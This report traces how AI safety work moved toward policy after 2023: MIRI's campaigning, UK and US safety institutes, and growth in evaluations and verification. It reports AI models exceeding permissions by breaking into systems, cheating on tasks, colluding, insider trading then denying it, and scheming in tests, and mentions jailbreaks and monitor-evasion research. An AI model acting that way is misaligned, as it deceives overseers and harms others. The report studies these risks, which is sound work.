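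MIRI's budget changed in the same way. The institute spent about $7.1 million in 2025, not far below the $7.7 million it spent in 2020, when its research staff was largest. For 2026 it budgeted roughly $8 million, including $3.2 million for outreach and $2.3 million for research. The research budget covered most of the governance work and a small amount of alignment research. MIRI did not know whether donors who had paid for alignment research would pay for campaigning, and its first fundraiser in six years raised $3.4 million against a target of $6 million. That doubt eased in early 2026, when the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz gave $10 million and an anonymous donor gave $2.9 million. Together with the fundraiser, these donations roughly tripled the institute's reserves, according to MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026).

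In 2026 the institute expanded its mass communication with a daily news service on AI that also covers jobs and privacy. It hopes that readers who come for those subjects will also read about extinction risk. In November it also launched an advertising campaign, with a video for cinemas and plans for outdoor advertisements in New York. A LessWrong user, rcc (2026), welcomed the attempt but pointed out that the video neither defined superintelligence nor gave a reason to think it would kill anyone. These omissions are a problem for a strategy that depends on voters and officials accepting steps 1 and 2 for themselves.

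### Slowing AI without giving up on alignment

Other people favored a similar policy without sharing MIRI's despair about research. Katja Grace, of the research group AI Impacts, had already spent many months urging colleagues to consider slowing AI when ChatGPT came out. Three weeks later, on 22 December 2022, Grace published *Let's think about slowing down AI* (Grace, 2022). It complained that people who feared extinction held alignment and slowing AI to different standards, putting great effort into alignment despite its great difficulty but treating the difficulty of slowing AI as a reason not to think about it.

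Grace did not say that alignment would fail, and had no strong view on whether any particular slowdown was wise. The essay mainly defends step 3. Grace listed valuable technologies that societies had held back out of caution or for ethical reasons, including nuclear power, human cloning and genetic modification. US regulators banned human trials of strep A vaccines from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the infection killed about 500,000 people a year worldwide. Grace also argued that slowing AI could mean more than a treaty. It could include persuading researchers and funders to work on something else, or agreeing in advance when a laboratory should stop.

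These cases show that commercial pressure does not make a technology inevitable. They are less useful as a guide to what campaigners can achieve, because several involved an established regulator or a widespread taboo, and people worried about AI would have to create one. The strep A ban also shows how much harm caution can do. Human genetic modification is perhaps the closest parallel, because it could make a country more competitive, yet governments have barely pursued it, even without an explicit agreement.

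Anthropic, an AI developer, took a related position in June 2026. According to MIRI's *Announcing: AI StopWatch* (2026), the company said it would be good for the world to have the option of slowing or temporarily pausing frontier development so that society and alignment research could keep up. Anthropic thus treated delay as a complement to alignment research.

Progress on alignment is the pace of research multiplied by the time available, so a year of delay is worth less when fewer people are doing the research. In the worked example, if a move into policy cut the pace to 0.75 of its present level, the 15 years of work would take 20, and policy would have to add 12 years instead of 7. A critic of MIRI similarly argued in 2024 that gaining a year was of little use if nobody did useful alignment research in it. This objection is weaker against a halt long enough for a new generation of researchers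 to start again, which is roughly what Soares and Yudkowsky wanted.

### Disputes over the argument

MIRI published one of the earliest dissents, by Lisa Thiergart, in a note to its January 2024 update. Thiergart accepted a short-term push for regulation but thought that in the longer run MIRI had a greater advantage over other organisations in research, and that much of this research should support regulation, for instance by working out how safety standards could measure danger. Over the next one to three years, Thiergart expected to achieve more by influencing decision-makers at AI companies and building a scientific consensus than by hoping for substantial regulation.

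Thiergart's objection disputes the value of extra effort by MIRI, not steps 1 and 2. Bourgon replied that all the alternatives looked worse, but that does not fully answer the objection, because Thiergart was proposing a different way of influencing policy. MIRI did take part of the advice, and its technical governance team does much of what Thiergart asked for. The forecast about regulation has also been correct so far for the halt that MIRI wanted most. In April 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders told a public forum that the US Senate had held no serious discussion of the threat to humanity.

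Some readers thought MIRI was too sure of step 2. One argued that perhaps 10 to 20 people had ever developed an original approach to alignment, many of them with similar assumptions, and that their failure proved little. Conceptual progress can be invisible until a breakthrough. Physicists spent decades looking for the ether, the medium they assumed light must travel through, until Einstein's 1905 theory made it unnecessary. This reader wanted more people to develop their own approaches, and worried about a drift towards policy and existing research agendas.

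The count of 10 to 20 is a personal guess, and stories about Einstein leave out the problems for which no comparable thinker appeared. The possibility of a breakthrough is also weak evidence that one will come within nine years. Still, the objection bears directly on step 4. If so few people have tried, one more original thinker could help a great deal, even if the field as a whole looks hopeless. The objection is a much weaker reason to add a tenth researcher to a team with a settled method.

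A related worry was that MIRI's pessimism would help cause the failure MIRI predicted. One commenter said the institute had demoralised young people who might have solved the problem. Another, who had also found the news demoralising, replied that people should do what they think will work rather than pretend to have hope to keep others trying.

A long-standing critic of MIRI recalled thinking in 2011 that it was overconfident about solving alignment quickly, and now thought it was overconfident about the difficulty. The critic put the chance of catastrophe from failed alignment at about 50%, with another 50% chance of losing most of the future's value even if alignment succeeded. The critic considered the combined risk of 75% (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5) more than enough to justify a pause. So a person can support a pause while being quite unsure that alignment will come too late. MIRI's strategy depended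 more on that premise. A commenter defending the strategy said they would be much less keen on government intervention without it.

Policy is slow too, and short timelines leave less time for it. A treaty that takes 6 years to negotiate can still help if dangerous AI is 8 years away, but it comes too late if dangerous AI is 2 years away. In *Orienting to 1 year AGI timelines* (November 2026), Nikola Jurkovic expected superintelligence perhaps by early 2028 unless somebody slowed it down, and argued that most non-technical people in AI safety were working on plans that would not produce results soon enough. Jurkovic recommended pressing AI companies to pause without waiting for governments, or lobbying California for a law or executive order within 6 to 12 months. Jurkovic thought lobbying Congress or the president made sense mainly after a much worse accident than any so far.

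In 2024, MIRI responded to the same problem by arguing that early work lays foundations that let governments act quickly if a disaster alarms them. Events have given that argument some support. MIRI noted that by autumn 2026, after a series of incidents with rogue AI, the heads of AI companies and more than a thousand employees had called for a possible slowdown. These calls still fall far short of an enforced halt.

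The worked example also assumes that research goes at a constant pace, but better models might make it more productive. Researchers can now experiment on systems that actually deceive or disobey, instead of reasoning about hypothetical ones. In 2022, Grace listed a version of this point among the arguments against slowing AI: if safety work is most useful just before dangerous AI arrives, the best plan may be to get close and then stop. Suppose research goes at the present pace for 4 years and at double pace for the next 4, completing 4 + 8 = 12 of the 15 years' work. The remaining 3 would take 1.5 years at double pace, so policy would have to add 1.5 years instead of 7.

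This makes research look much better, but also makes the timing of a pause critical. A year's pause at the end is worth twice as much as one now, provided that people recognise the danger point and can actually stop there. Competing companies have strong reasons to continue a little past it. A plan to stop late therefore needs the off switch that MIRI wanted governments to build, and somebody has to prepare it years ahead.

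The most ambitious hope for the technical side is that AI will do the alignment research. A tenfold speed-up would cut the 15 years of work to 1.5. But the same systems would probably also speed up the development of more capable AI, and if that went ten times as fast too, the 8 years available would shrink to 0.8, and alignment would still not be solved in time. To finish without a pause, AI would have to speed up alignment research at least 1.875 times as much as it speeds up the development of more capable AI. With both ten times as fast, however, the gap would be only 0.7 years, so a pause of about eight months in developing stronger AI could be enough, instead of seven years, as long as the automated alignment work continued.

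AI can now do a good deal of research. An OpenAI model solved a famous open problem in mathematics in the first half of 2026, and in November METR reported on how far AI had automated AI research at Anthropic. Jurkovic considered the report substantial evidence that superintelligence was less than two years away, and cited an extrapolation that put the speed-up some months ahead of *AI 2027*, a scenario that many people had thought extremely fast. This evidence about AI research in general makes automated alignment research more plausible, but it also suggests that there is less time to solve alignment.

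Alignment research may be harder to hand over to AI than mathematics because its results are harder to check. A computer can often confirm a proof, but the flaws in a proposal for controlling a system smarter than its makers may not show until the system exists. Commenters on MIRI's 2024 update already feared that most people would be unable to tell real alignment progress from fake, and AI could produce many convincing fakes.

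The researchers would also be AI systems whose alignment is in doubt. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* (Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien, 2026) recounts how, over the summer of 2026, agents at OpenAI got onto the internet without permission, broke into other companies' systems and worked together to cheat on their tasks. Agents that cheat on ordinary work could also cheat on safety research, where people would find it harder to notice. Jurkovic put advocacy for a pause first but wanted some people to work on alignment and on control of the earliest automated researchers, in case superintelligence arrives soon anyway.

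## Which senior alignment researchers joined government institutes, and what did they do there?

Paul Christiano and Geoffrey Irving, probably the two most prominent alignment researchers to join government institutes, both started as technical staff in April 2024. They still had hope for alignment research, whereas MIRI's leaders had turned to policy because they had lost it. Irving considered alignment solvable but feared that companies would build very powerful AI first, according to TIME's profile *Geoffrey Irving*. By the summer of 2026, Christiano and Irving were each leading a non-profit that does alignment research.

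### Who went, and for how long

The UK taskforce's first senior recruits came from universities and kept their ties to them. Yarin Gal, who led a machine learning group at Oxford, became Research Director in September 2023 and remained an associate professor, according to the Frontier AI Taskforce's *first progress report* (2023). Gal was still one of three research directors in May 2024 but does not appear on a later list of leaders from the British institute (UK AISI). David Krueger, an alignment researcher at Cambridge, left after six months. Krueger had joined to help plan the taskforce's research before the Bletchley summit, so the job was probably temporary from the start.

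Geoffrey Irving had worked on alignment at OpenAI and led the Scalable Alignment Team at Google DeepMind. He was best known for debate, a proposal in which AI systems argue over an answer so that a person can judge a question too hard to check directly. Hogarth (2024) recalled in the institute's *third progress report* that when the taskforce began hiring in July 2023, one potential recruit doubted it would ever get "someone like Geoffrey Irving". Irving left DeepMind that December, joined the institute as Research Director in April 2024, and later became Chief Scientist.

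Christiano joined OpenAI in 2017 after a doctorate in learning theory and eventually ran its language model alignment team, according to the podcast AXRP (2021). His work there helped establish learning from human feedback. In 2021 he left to found the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit for theoretical alignment research. ARC also started the evaluation project that later became METR, so he had experience testing models before entering government. He joined the UK taskforce's advisory board in September 2023 and became head of AI safety at the US institute in April 2024. He stayed on after the change of president, when the institute became CAISI, and later held the title of senior technical adviser.

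In *Returning to ARC*, posted by early August 2026, Christiano announced a return to the non-profit as executive director, while still spending some time advising governments and AI companies. A month later Christiano joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls OpenAI, and its safety and security committee. Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* also reported a seat on the company's board, but the foundation describes that role as a non-voting observer. The foundation also said that Christiano, still an adviser at CAISI, would take no part in CAISI's matters concerning OpenAI or in any of its model evaluations, which had been the main task of the 2024 job.

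| Researcher | Previous post | Government role | Next or parallel post |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yarin Gal | Associate professor, Oxford | Research Director, UK, from September 2023 and still in post in May 2024 | Kept the Oxford post |
| David Krueger | Assistant professor, Cambridge | Helped plan UK research for about six months, until February 2024 | Academia and advocacy |
| Geoffrey Irving | Team leader, Google DeepMind | Research Director, then Chief Scientist, UK, April 2024 to about mid-2026 | Co-founder of Resolution, an alignment non-profit |
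| Paul Christiano | Head of ARC | Head of AI safety, US, from April 2024, later senior technical adviser | Executive director of ARC and OpenAI Foundation board member, 2026 |

Many of the British institute's other leaders did not come from alignment research. Chris Summerfield, the third research director, was a professor of cognitive neuroscience at Oxford. Jade Leung led governance work at OpenAI before becoming the institute's Chief Technology Officer, a move from governance towards technical work.

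Hogarth, the institute's chair, tracked recruitment by adding up the staff's years of experience in frontier AI. The total rose from 3 years in June 2023 to 150 in October and 168 in January 2024, when the institute had 23 technical researchers with an average of about seven years each. The total shows that the institute hired experienced people, but it is a poor guide to how much experience alignment research lost, because it counts years spent making models more capable the same as years spent on safety.

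### What government had to offer

In *Why I joined AISI*, Irving gave two main reasons for the move. First, safety research was progressing too slowly compared with AI, and every existing approach had major problems to solve before anyone could rely on it. Governments therefore needed to understand the risks well enough to help companies coordinate on safer decisions. Second, technical people working close to policy were even scarcer than technical safety researchers in general, especially at senior level.

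Irving's second reason was that the field needed more technical safety researchers doing policy-related work, though it would be bad if all of them did. The argument for policy depends on this claim about extra effort. All but one of the people Irving consulted agreed that the institute was the better choice. Irving had also been uneasy about working at a company, where safety research can speed up AI progress as well as make it safer.

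Access to unreleased models was one of the institute's main attractions. ARC Evals, a non-profit, had also obtained such access, but only at each company's discretion. The companies' promises to the UK government were also voluntary, but the Prime Minister had announced them publicly, which made them harder to drop quietly. By February 2024 the institute had begun testing models before release, as agreed at Bletchley.

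Computing power was another attraction. The Frontier AI Taskforce's *second progress report* (2023) said that industry researchers had far more of it than those in universities and government. The taskforce helped set up Isambard-AI, a supercomputer at the University of Bristol with thousands of specialised chips, partly so that taskforce staff could run experiments such as large-scale interpretability studies.

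Government researchers with security clearance can also work with classified information, which is particularly useful when testing whether a model could help someone make a weapon. The director of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, sat on the taskforce's advisory board. Shortly before the Bletchley summit, the government published a paper on AI risk that included previously classified material.

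Joining a government institute also gave researchers the attention of people in power. Within days of starting, Irving was helping with the technical wording of the commitments that companies would make in Seoul, and he later attended the summit with the British delegation. An outside researcher might have commented on the same text, but would have had much less chance of changing it.

The American institute had some of these advantages but was in a weaker position. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Apple and Meta had signed up to help with its guidelines and standards, while Elon Musk's xAI and Tesla had not. In February 2025 most of its staff were still probationary employees, which exposed them to the layoffs then spreading through federal agencies.

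### The dispute over Christiano

In March 2024, before Christiano's appointment was official, VentureBeat's *NIST staffers revolt against potential appointment of effective altruist AI researcher* reported that staff at NIST, the standards agency that housed the US institute, had threatened to resign over it. The article cited at least two anonymous sources with direct knowledge of the situation.

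Staff reportedly objected to Christiano's ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, and to longtermism, which gives priority to humanity's long-term future. They feared that these ties would compromise the institute's objectivity. Critics of effective altruism also thought that its focus on extinction drew attention away from problems people could already measure, such as bias and misinformation. One source complained that the agency had rushed the hiring, and Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo reportedly made the choice herself. Members of Congress from both parties had already criticised NIST for a lack of transparency over planned research grants, including a possible one to RAND, a think tank with links to effective altruism.

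Divyansh Kaushik of the Federation of American Scientists defended Christiano's appointment. President Biden's executive order had told NIST to work on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, and Kaushik considered Christiano "extremely qualified" for that. He also welcomed the quick hire because the order's deadlines were short. But he understood why NIST's scientists, who were used to careful measurement, were apprehensive about the agency building a testing programme for hypothetical risks. He thought Raimondo should reconsider the appointment if it drove out leading scientists.

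The official reply did not address these complaints directly. In the U.S. Department of Commerce's *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Expansion of U.S. AI Safety Institute*, Raimondo called Christiano and four other new leaders "the best in their fields". Laurie Locascio, the director of NIST, said they would help establish the measurement science needed for safe AI, which was the closest the reply came to answering the complaints about method. One of the other four, the Stanford political scientist Rob Reich, was responsible for bringing in views from civil society.

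There is little evidence of a revolt. VentureBeat did not say whether its sources worked at NIST, and Ars Technica found no public sign in April that any staff were considering leaving. The Commerce Department does not comment on staffing, so some staff may have resigned quietly. The worry about method has a basis apart from the anonymous sources, because a standards agency normally measures properties that a product already has, while Christiano's job included looking for dangerous abilities that models might only be starting to acquire.

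### The technical work

Christiano's official duties were to design and run tests of frontier models, mainly for abilities that could threaten national security, and to advise on testing methods and on ways to reduce the risks found. Such work is rarely credited to one person, and some of it is confidential. Irving has described his job at the British institute in more detail.

When Irving arrived, most of the UK institute's technical work consisted of evaluations. Irving had asked in an earlier meeting what else there would be to do, and when a staff member asked for ideas, Irving filled a whiteboard with topics. The main one became safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Irving concentrated on loss of control, covering both weak and strong models. If a model is too weak to do severe harm, its developer can argue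 safety on that basis. Once a model is strong enough for misalignment to matter, the developer has to show that safeguards would contain it or that it would not try to cause harm.

Irving wrote in *Reflections on AISI* that the institute's work depended on how far each risk had developed. Companies already had safeguards to stop people using models for biological weapons, so the institute's researchers could try to break them. In its April 2024 tests of publicly available models, the institute had found that even basic jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's restrictions) could defeat the safeguards.

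Loss of control was harder to study because no company had defences against it when the institute started. So one team of the institute's researchers built a simulated defence, such as a monitor that watches what a model does, and another tried to get past it. This is research on AI control, which aims to prevent harm even from a model that is trying to cause it. OpenAI and Anthropic have since started using such monitors. Irving does not say how much the institute's research contributed to that, and the companies had their own reasons to build them.

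Irving's advisory work became much broader over two years. At first about 80% of it was on safety cases, and the rest covered everything else, from the statistics of testing to forecasts of AI progress. By the end only 20% was on a specialised subject, now alignment, and the rest was spread across most of the institute's research teams. The institute grew from 23 technical researchers in February 2024 to more than 100, so a senior researcher had many more people to advise.

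### The Alignment Project

The British institute also funded alignment research by others through the Alignment Project, which it launched in July 2025 with over £15 million (about $20 million at the time) from an international group of funders. Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* compared this with the roughly $12 million that Open Philanthropy, which also funds Transformer, gave to technical alignment and oversight projects in 2024. The two figures are not quite comparable, because the first is a one-off fund and the second is an annual total.

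By February 2026 the fund had grown to £27 million, and the institute announced its first 60 grants. UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. Staff shortlisted 101 and helped those applicants improve their plans before outside experts reviewed them. Fewer than 8% of applicants received grants, so a shortage of money or good proposals, rather than of interest, limited the number of awards. The successful projects came from 8 countries, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*.

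Some of this money was private. OpenAI gave £5.6 million, about a fifth of the total, and the other backers included Anthropic, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, philanthropic funders, and government bodies in Canada and Australia. Some partners supported researchers in their own countries. Amii (2026), an AI institute in Alberta, announced that four Canadian researchers had received grants through a Canadian programme.

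Grants ranged from £50,000 to £1 million, and some came with computing time and advice from the institute's alignment researchers. UK AISI's *Our priority research areas* sets the goals of stopping AI systems from carrying out dangerous actions even if they attempt them (control) and designing systems that do not attempt them (alignment in the strict sense).

The institute singled out three projects to show the range:

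- LawZero, a non-profit founded by Yoshua Bengio, is building a system called Scientist AI. One part proposes hypotheses and another checks them, and the two communicate in ordinary language so that people can follow the reasoning. LawZero trains the checker to have as little agency as possible, which should reduce the risk of hidden aims.
- Dirk Bergemann of Yale, Stephen Morris of MIT and colleagues are applying the economics of incentives and information. They study, for example, whether making an AI system forget some of what it has seen could help to control its behaviour.
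- Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli of Stanford are working on the procedure that adjusts a network during training. With current procedures nobody can easily predict which of many possible solutions the network will settle on. Theirs should follow a known probability distribution, and they want to test whether it can steer training towards safer results.

Bergemann and Morris are economists from outside the AI safety field, narrowly defined. The fund also supported mathematicians and cognitive scientists. If these researchers keep working on alignment after their grants end, the institute will have added people to the field whom a count of safety organisations would miss.

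In February 2026 ministers promised a second round of the fund that summer. A later notice, UK AISI's *The Alignment Project*, says that the first round gave more than £27 million to over 60 projects, and that the institute is unlikely to run a similar programme in 2026, though it expects to offer other academic grants. By then several of the researchers behind the project had left or were leaving.

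### From the institute to Resolution

In June 2026 Irving and two members of the institute's alignment team, Alex Holness-Tofts and Jacob Pfau, joined researchers from Timaeus, an alignment theory group, to found a non-profit called Sequent. More of the team followed. Clark (2026) reported the launch in *Import AI 461* under the words "Alignment is not on track". The founders soon renamed the non-profit Resolution. They want to find principled reasons to expect a system that behaves well in tests to behave well outside them, and to use AI to automate much of the research. They planned to have 40 to 80 staff within two years.

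Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, gave the new group far more than the institute's fund had distributed. Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* describes $108 million of basic funding, about three times the Alignment Project's £27 million, and another $52 million that depends on hiring and computing needs. The grant process took six weeks from the first conversation.

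Irving gave family reasons for leaving the institute and moving back to California, and he still recommended it to other senior researchers, so his departure is poor evidence that government was a bad place for alignment work. Resolution's founders wanted independence from AI companies because they thought company research had narrowed to too few approaches, and because they wanted to be free to speak out if they found that alignment was too hard. Their stated reasons concerned companies rather than government, though a civil servant might also find it hard to speak out in that way.

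### What alignment research gave up

Before joining government, Christiano mainly researched learning from human feedback at OpenAI and then theory at ARC. The theoretical work continued after April 2024. By May 2026, ARC had published a post on joint research by Christiano and at least five others, and Irving had provided comments. Meanwhile, ARC had developed a new line of research, with Jacob Hilton in a leading role.

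That line of research deals with behaviour too rare to find by testing. If a model does something catastrophic once in a billion uses, a million test runs would have only about a 0.1% chance of catching it. ARC wants to estimate such probabilities by analysing the network's internal structure instead. Its researchers conjecture that this kind of method can always do at least as well as random sampling, as a talk on *Low probability estimation* explains. They have been studying the idea in simple networks with random weights, which are very different from the models Christiano was testing for the government. On returning, Christiano called the agenda an ambitious bet and planned to make it the main focus for six months, which suggests that government work had left too little time for it.

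Irving had earlier worked on debate, learning from human feedback and some of DeepMind's first language models. In government, he mainly researched safety cases and later alignment, and spent much more time advising others. The possible loss to research is smaller for Gal and Krueger, since Gal kept his Oxford post and Krueger returned to academia within months.

Comparing these researchers' publications before and during government service cannot show what they would have done otherwise. Papers can appear long after the work is done, and much government testing never becomes a paper. The researchers might not have produced more had they stayed in their previous jobs. At DeepMind, Irving could have spent the two years on the kind of company research that Resolution's founders consider too narrow. With Christiano there full time, ARC might have found its new approach sooner or kept to an older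 one for longer.

In 2023 the move felt to Irving like setting aside technical safety research to advise on policy, because most of the research Irving wanted to do seemed to need an AI company's models and computing power. Irving later called this "a bad take", having found much more room for independent research than expected, including at the institute. Irving was about to start an independent research group and was still recruiting for the institute, which gave Irving reasons to speak well of both. Still, the institute's control experiments and alignment grants support the claim.

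A senior researcher may also contribute more through other work than through their own papers. The Alignment Project's grants average about £450,000. If each paid for two researchers for two years, 60 grants would fund 240 researcher-years. Even if 90% of that work would have happened without the fund, 24 researcher-years would remain, compared with the roughly two years Irving spent in government. A move out of full-time research could therefore increase the total amount of alignment research, though these figures don't prove a net gain, because a year of Irving's time could be worth several of a typical grant-holder's and many other people built the fund.

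Christiano stayed involved in policy after returning to ARC. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) put the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control at 4% over the next year and 15% over three years, and argued that reducing it to an acceptable level would take domestic and international coordination. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* that by mid-November Christiano considered an AI takeover within a year "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk". Speaking as a private citizen, he wanted companies to stop improving their training algorithms until they could protect them from theft, which might take six to twelve months. If a company slowed down for safety while its methods were easy to steal, a rival could steal them and pull ahead.

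## How did the needs of policymakers change technical safety research?

Policymakers changed technical safety research mainly by creating a demand for tests. Officials who want to regulate a dangerous ability need to know when a model has it, and in early 2023 only a handful of people were trying to measure that. By 2026 these tests, known as evaluations, were one of the field's largest technical subjects. They account for 12 of the 82 non-grant events between 2024 and mid-2026 in the dataset of AI safety history, the same number as interpretability.

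### From a rule to a test

Regulators can't enforce a rule about dangerous models without a way to identify them. Computing power is the easiest measure to use, because a company knows how much it used in a training run and can report the figure. President Biden's 2023 order set its threshold at 10²⁶ operations, and the EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses a systemic risk. But computing power is a rough guide to what a model can do. Developers keep getting more capability from the same amount, so a new model below the threshold may be more dangerous than an old one above it.

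Capability thresholds are closer to what officials fear. A threshold starts as a description in a policy document, such as "can help a science graduate make a biological weapon". Researchers then have to write tasks that test for it, decide how to score them, set a cut-off, recruit experts to mark the answers, and build the software that lets a model use tools. When a new model gets nearly everything right, they have to start again. Companies and institutes hire people to do this work, which can take years.

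Ajeya Cotra, then at Open Philanthropy, was interviewed for *Big Picture AI Safety*, a write-up of 17 conversations with experts between March 2023 and February 2024. Cotra hoped that developers would foresee from the trend in tests on earlier models that GPT-7 would be dangerous, before they tested GPT-7 itself. The company would already have written down what to do at that point, such as tightening its security and informing particular people in government.

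Other interviewees had similar hopes. Eight thought technical solutions were important for preventing a catastrophe, and five of those meant thorough safety tests. Among the seven who favoured regulation, the most common proposal was compulsory testing before release. The sample was small and included nobody from MIRI, but it suggests that testing attracted so much support because both people who trusted companies to act voluntarily and people who wanted laws could use the results.

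### Where the demand came from

AI companies wrote the first thresholds themselves. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, with safety levels modelled on those for laboratories that handle dangerous germs. OpenAI followed in December and Google DeepMind in May 2024. Anthropic's first version required new tests after every fourfold increase in effective computing power, so a single large training run could need several rounds of tests. ARC Evals, which tested AI models, had promoted such policies and advised Anthropic on its policy, so it helped create demand for its own work.

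The Seoul commitments of May 2024 spread the practice to companies with much smaller safety teams, including Samsung, China's Zhipu and the Korean search company Naver. The signatories promised to set thresholds and not to develop or release a model if they could not keep its risks below them. They were supposed to publish their frameworks before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. Several missed the deadline, and nobody had the power to penalise them.

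The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, has more force. Companies can choose whether to sign it, but the AI Act imposes the underlying duties either way, and signing is the simplest way to show compliance. The code's safety chapter covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation. Signatories must evaluate their most capable models for these risks and, in most cases, bring in independent testers. Meta refused to sign, and xAI signed only the safety chapter.

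### One threshold, from framework to release

Anthropic's policy, as revised in October 2024, for example, set the threshold covering biological weapons at the ability to significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use weapons of mass destruction. A model that reached this threshold would need the company's third level of safeguards. According to *Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025* (Berger, 2025), Anthropic and OpenAI had both said by early 2025 that their models were getting close to such thresholds.

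Anthropic ran a controlled trial of Claude Opus 4 and described it in the model's system card, the technical report that accompanies a release. Groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group could use only the internet, while another also had Opus 4 with its safeguards removed. The internet group's plans scored 25% on average and the Opus group's scored 63%, about 2.5 times as high. Anthropic considered a ratio of up to 2.8 acceptable and a ratio of 5 or more a significant additional risk.

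Opus 4 passed on the number alone, but each average had a margin of error of 13 percentage points. If both were wrong by the full margin in opposite directions, the true factor could be as low as 50 ÷ 38 ≈ 1.3 or as high as 76 ÷ 12 ≈ 6.3, which is well into the dangerous range. Anthropic had ruled out that any earlier model had reached the threshold, but decided it could not do so for Opus 4. In May 2025 it released the model with the stronger safeguards as a precaution, including better protection against theft of the model and filters that block dangerous conversations about biology.

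The evaluation changed the terms of the release but did not prevent it, and the decision depended on judgement as much as on the score. OpenAI went further in August 2026, when it concluded that it could not rule out critical hacking abilities in its next model, Astra. It paused some work and slowed the model down (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk*). By 1 September, after more tests, OpenAI had decided that Astra did meet the threshold for critical hacking abilities. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, the model could, with the right tools, find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI released it that week with stronger safeguards.

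In both cases the company acted when it could no longer show that the model was below the threshold, before it had proof that the model was above it. Showing that a model lacks an ability is harder for testers than showing that it has one. One successful attack can prove that the ability exists, but ruling it out takes a wide range of tests and a good argument that they were hard enough.

### Organisations built around testing

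METR, which was called ARC Evals until December 2023, began with the yes-or-no question of whether a model could copy itself, and concluded that GPT-4 could not. It later developed a continuous measure. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, then finds the task length at which a model's success rate falls to half. In March 2025 it reported that this length had doubled about every seven months since 2019. At that rate, if models could manage one-hour tasks now, models 21 months later would manage eight-hour tasks. Cotra had wanted a trend of this kind because it gives officials some warning before a model reaches a threshold.

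Apollo Research started in London in 2023, working on interpretability and tests for deception. The deception tests brought it to policymakers' attention almost at once. At the Bletchley summit it showed a version of GPT-4 that, while playing a stock trader in a simulation, traded on an insider tip and then denied it. In December 2024 it reported that five of six leading models schemed against their developers or users in at least one of its tests. Lee Sharkey, the co-founder who had led its interpretability research, later left for Goodfire, an interpretability company, and Apollo concentrated on scheming.

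Testing was part of the purpose of government institutes. Britain's AISI aims to give governments a scientific understanding of the risks, and its *Frontier AI Trends Report* draws on research into more than 30 leading systems over two years. Much of this research measured what models can do in chemistry, biology and hacking. A mission like AISI's favours research whose results officials can use within months over work such as a theory of ideal agents, which might be useful in a decade.

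The institute's tests have since moved closer to alignment research. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) examined whether four models would try to sabotage safety research while working as research assistants in a simulated AI company. This is a test of alignment, though its immediate purpose is to inform a government.

### What funders paid for

Open Philanthropy's technical team spent roughly $25 million on better benchmarks for AI agents, which use tools to carry out tasks instead of only answering questions. Berger reported that the American and British governments, OpenAI and Anthropic were already using some of the results to measure whether AI could help with cyberattacks or with creating a pandemic.

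A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks that anyone can run on any model. Cybench, from researchers at Stanford, consists of 40 hacking challenges taken from competitions, so testers can compare a model's results with the fastest human team's times. When the US institute ran Cybench on OpenAI's o1 in December 2024, o1 solved 45%, compared with 35% for the best earlier model the institute had tested.

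The dataset of AI safety history contains $96.7 million for evaluations, nearly all of it from 2024 and 2025 and none from before. Most of the total came from public bodies:

| Source | Amount |
|---|---|
| Canada's AI safety institute | $36.5m |
| Australia's AI safety institute | $19.7m |
| US institute at NIST | $10.0m |
| Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropy | $10.0m |
| EU AI Office | $9.8m |
| AI Safety Fund, run by an industry body | $9.2m |
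| Open Philanthropy | $1.5m |

The evaluation total includes the entire budgets of the Canadian and Australian institutes, which will spend part of the money on other research. It includes only $1.5 million from Open Philanthropy, so the dataset must have missed most of its benchmark programme or put it in another category. Leaving out the two institutes and replacing the $1.5 million with $25 million gives about $64 million. The evaluation total also leaves out most British spending and AI companies' own testing. The size of the sudden increase after 2023 is therefore much less certain than the increase itself.

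### Beyond testing models

Evaluations are the largest part of technical AI governance, but the area also covers problems that have little to do with how a model behaves. Ben Cottier, also interviewed for *Big Picture AI Safety*, wanted research on how an international watchdog could detect the training of a large model. A treaty to limit AI would be worth little without a way to do this.

Yonadav Shavit's *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), a founding paper on verifying compliance with rules on AI training, proposed a system of inspections. Each specialised chip would occasionally save a snapshot of the network it was training, and the company would keep a full record of the training run. Inspectors would examine a sample of chips, then repeat short stretches of the training to check that the recorded process produced the snapshots. Governments would also have to track who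 owned the chips, because a company could otherwise train a forbidden model on chips unknown to inspectors.

Anka Reuel, Ben Bucknall and colleagues set out a research agenda for the area in *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024). They argue that this work can help policymakers see where they need to act, judge whether a proposed rule would work, and enforce it afterwards. Many of the open problems are about access. For example, an outside auditor may need to look inside a model, but the company that owns it has good reasons not to hand over the model file, which a rival could copy.

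Newer work tends to assume that any single safeguard may fail. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Mauricio Baker and colleagues, 2025) combines six ways of checking that countries keep to an agreement. Some rely on security features in the chips, others on separate monitoring devices, and others on people, such as whistleblowers. A government would have to get past all six to cheat undetected.

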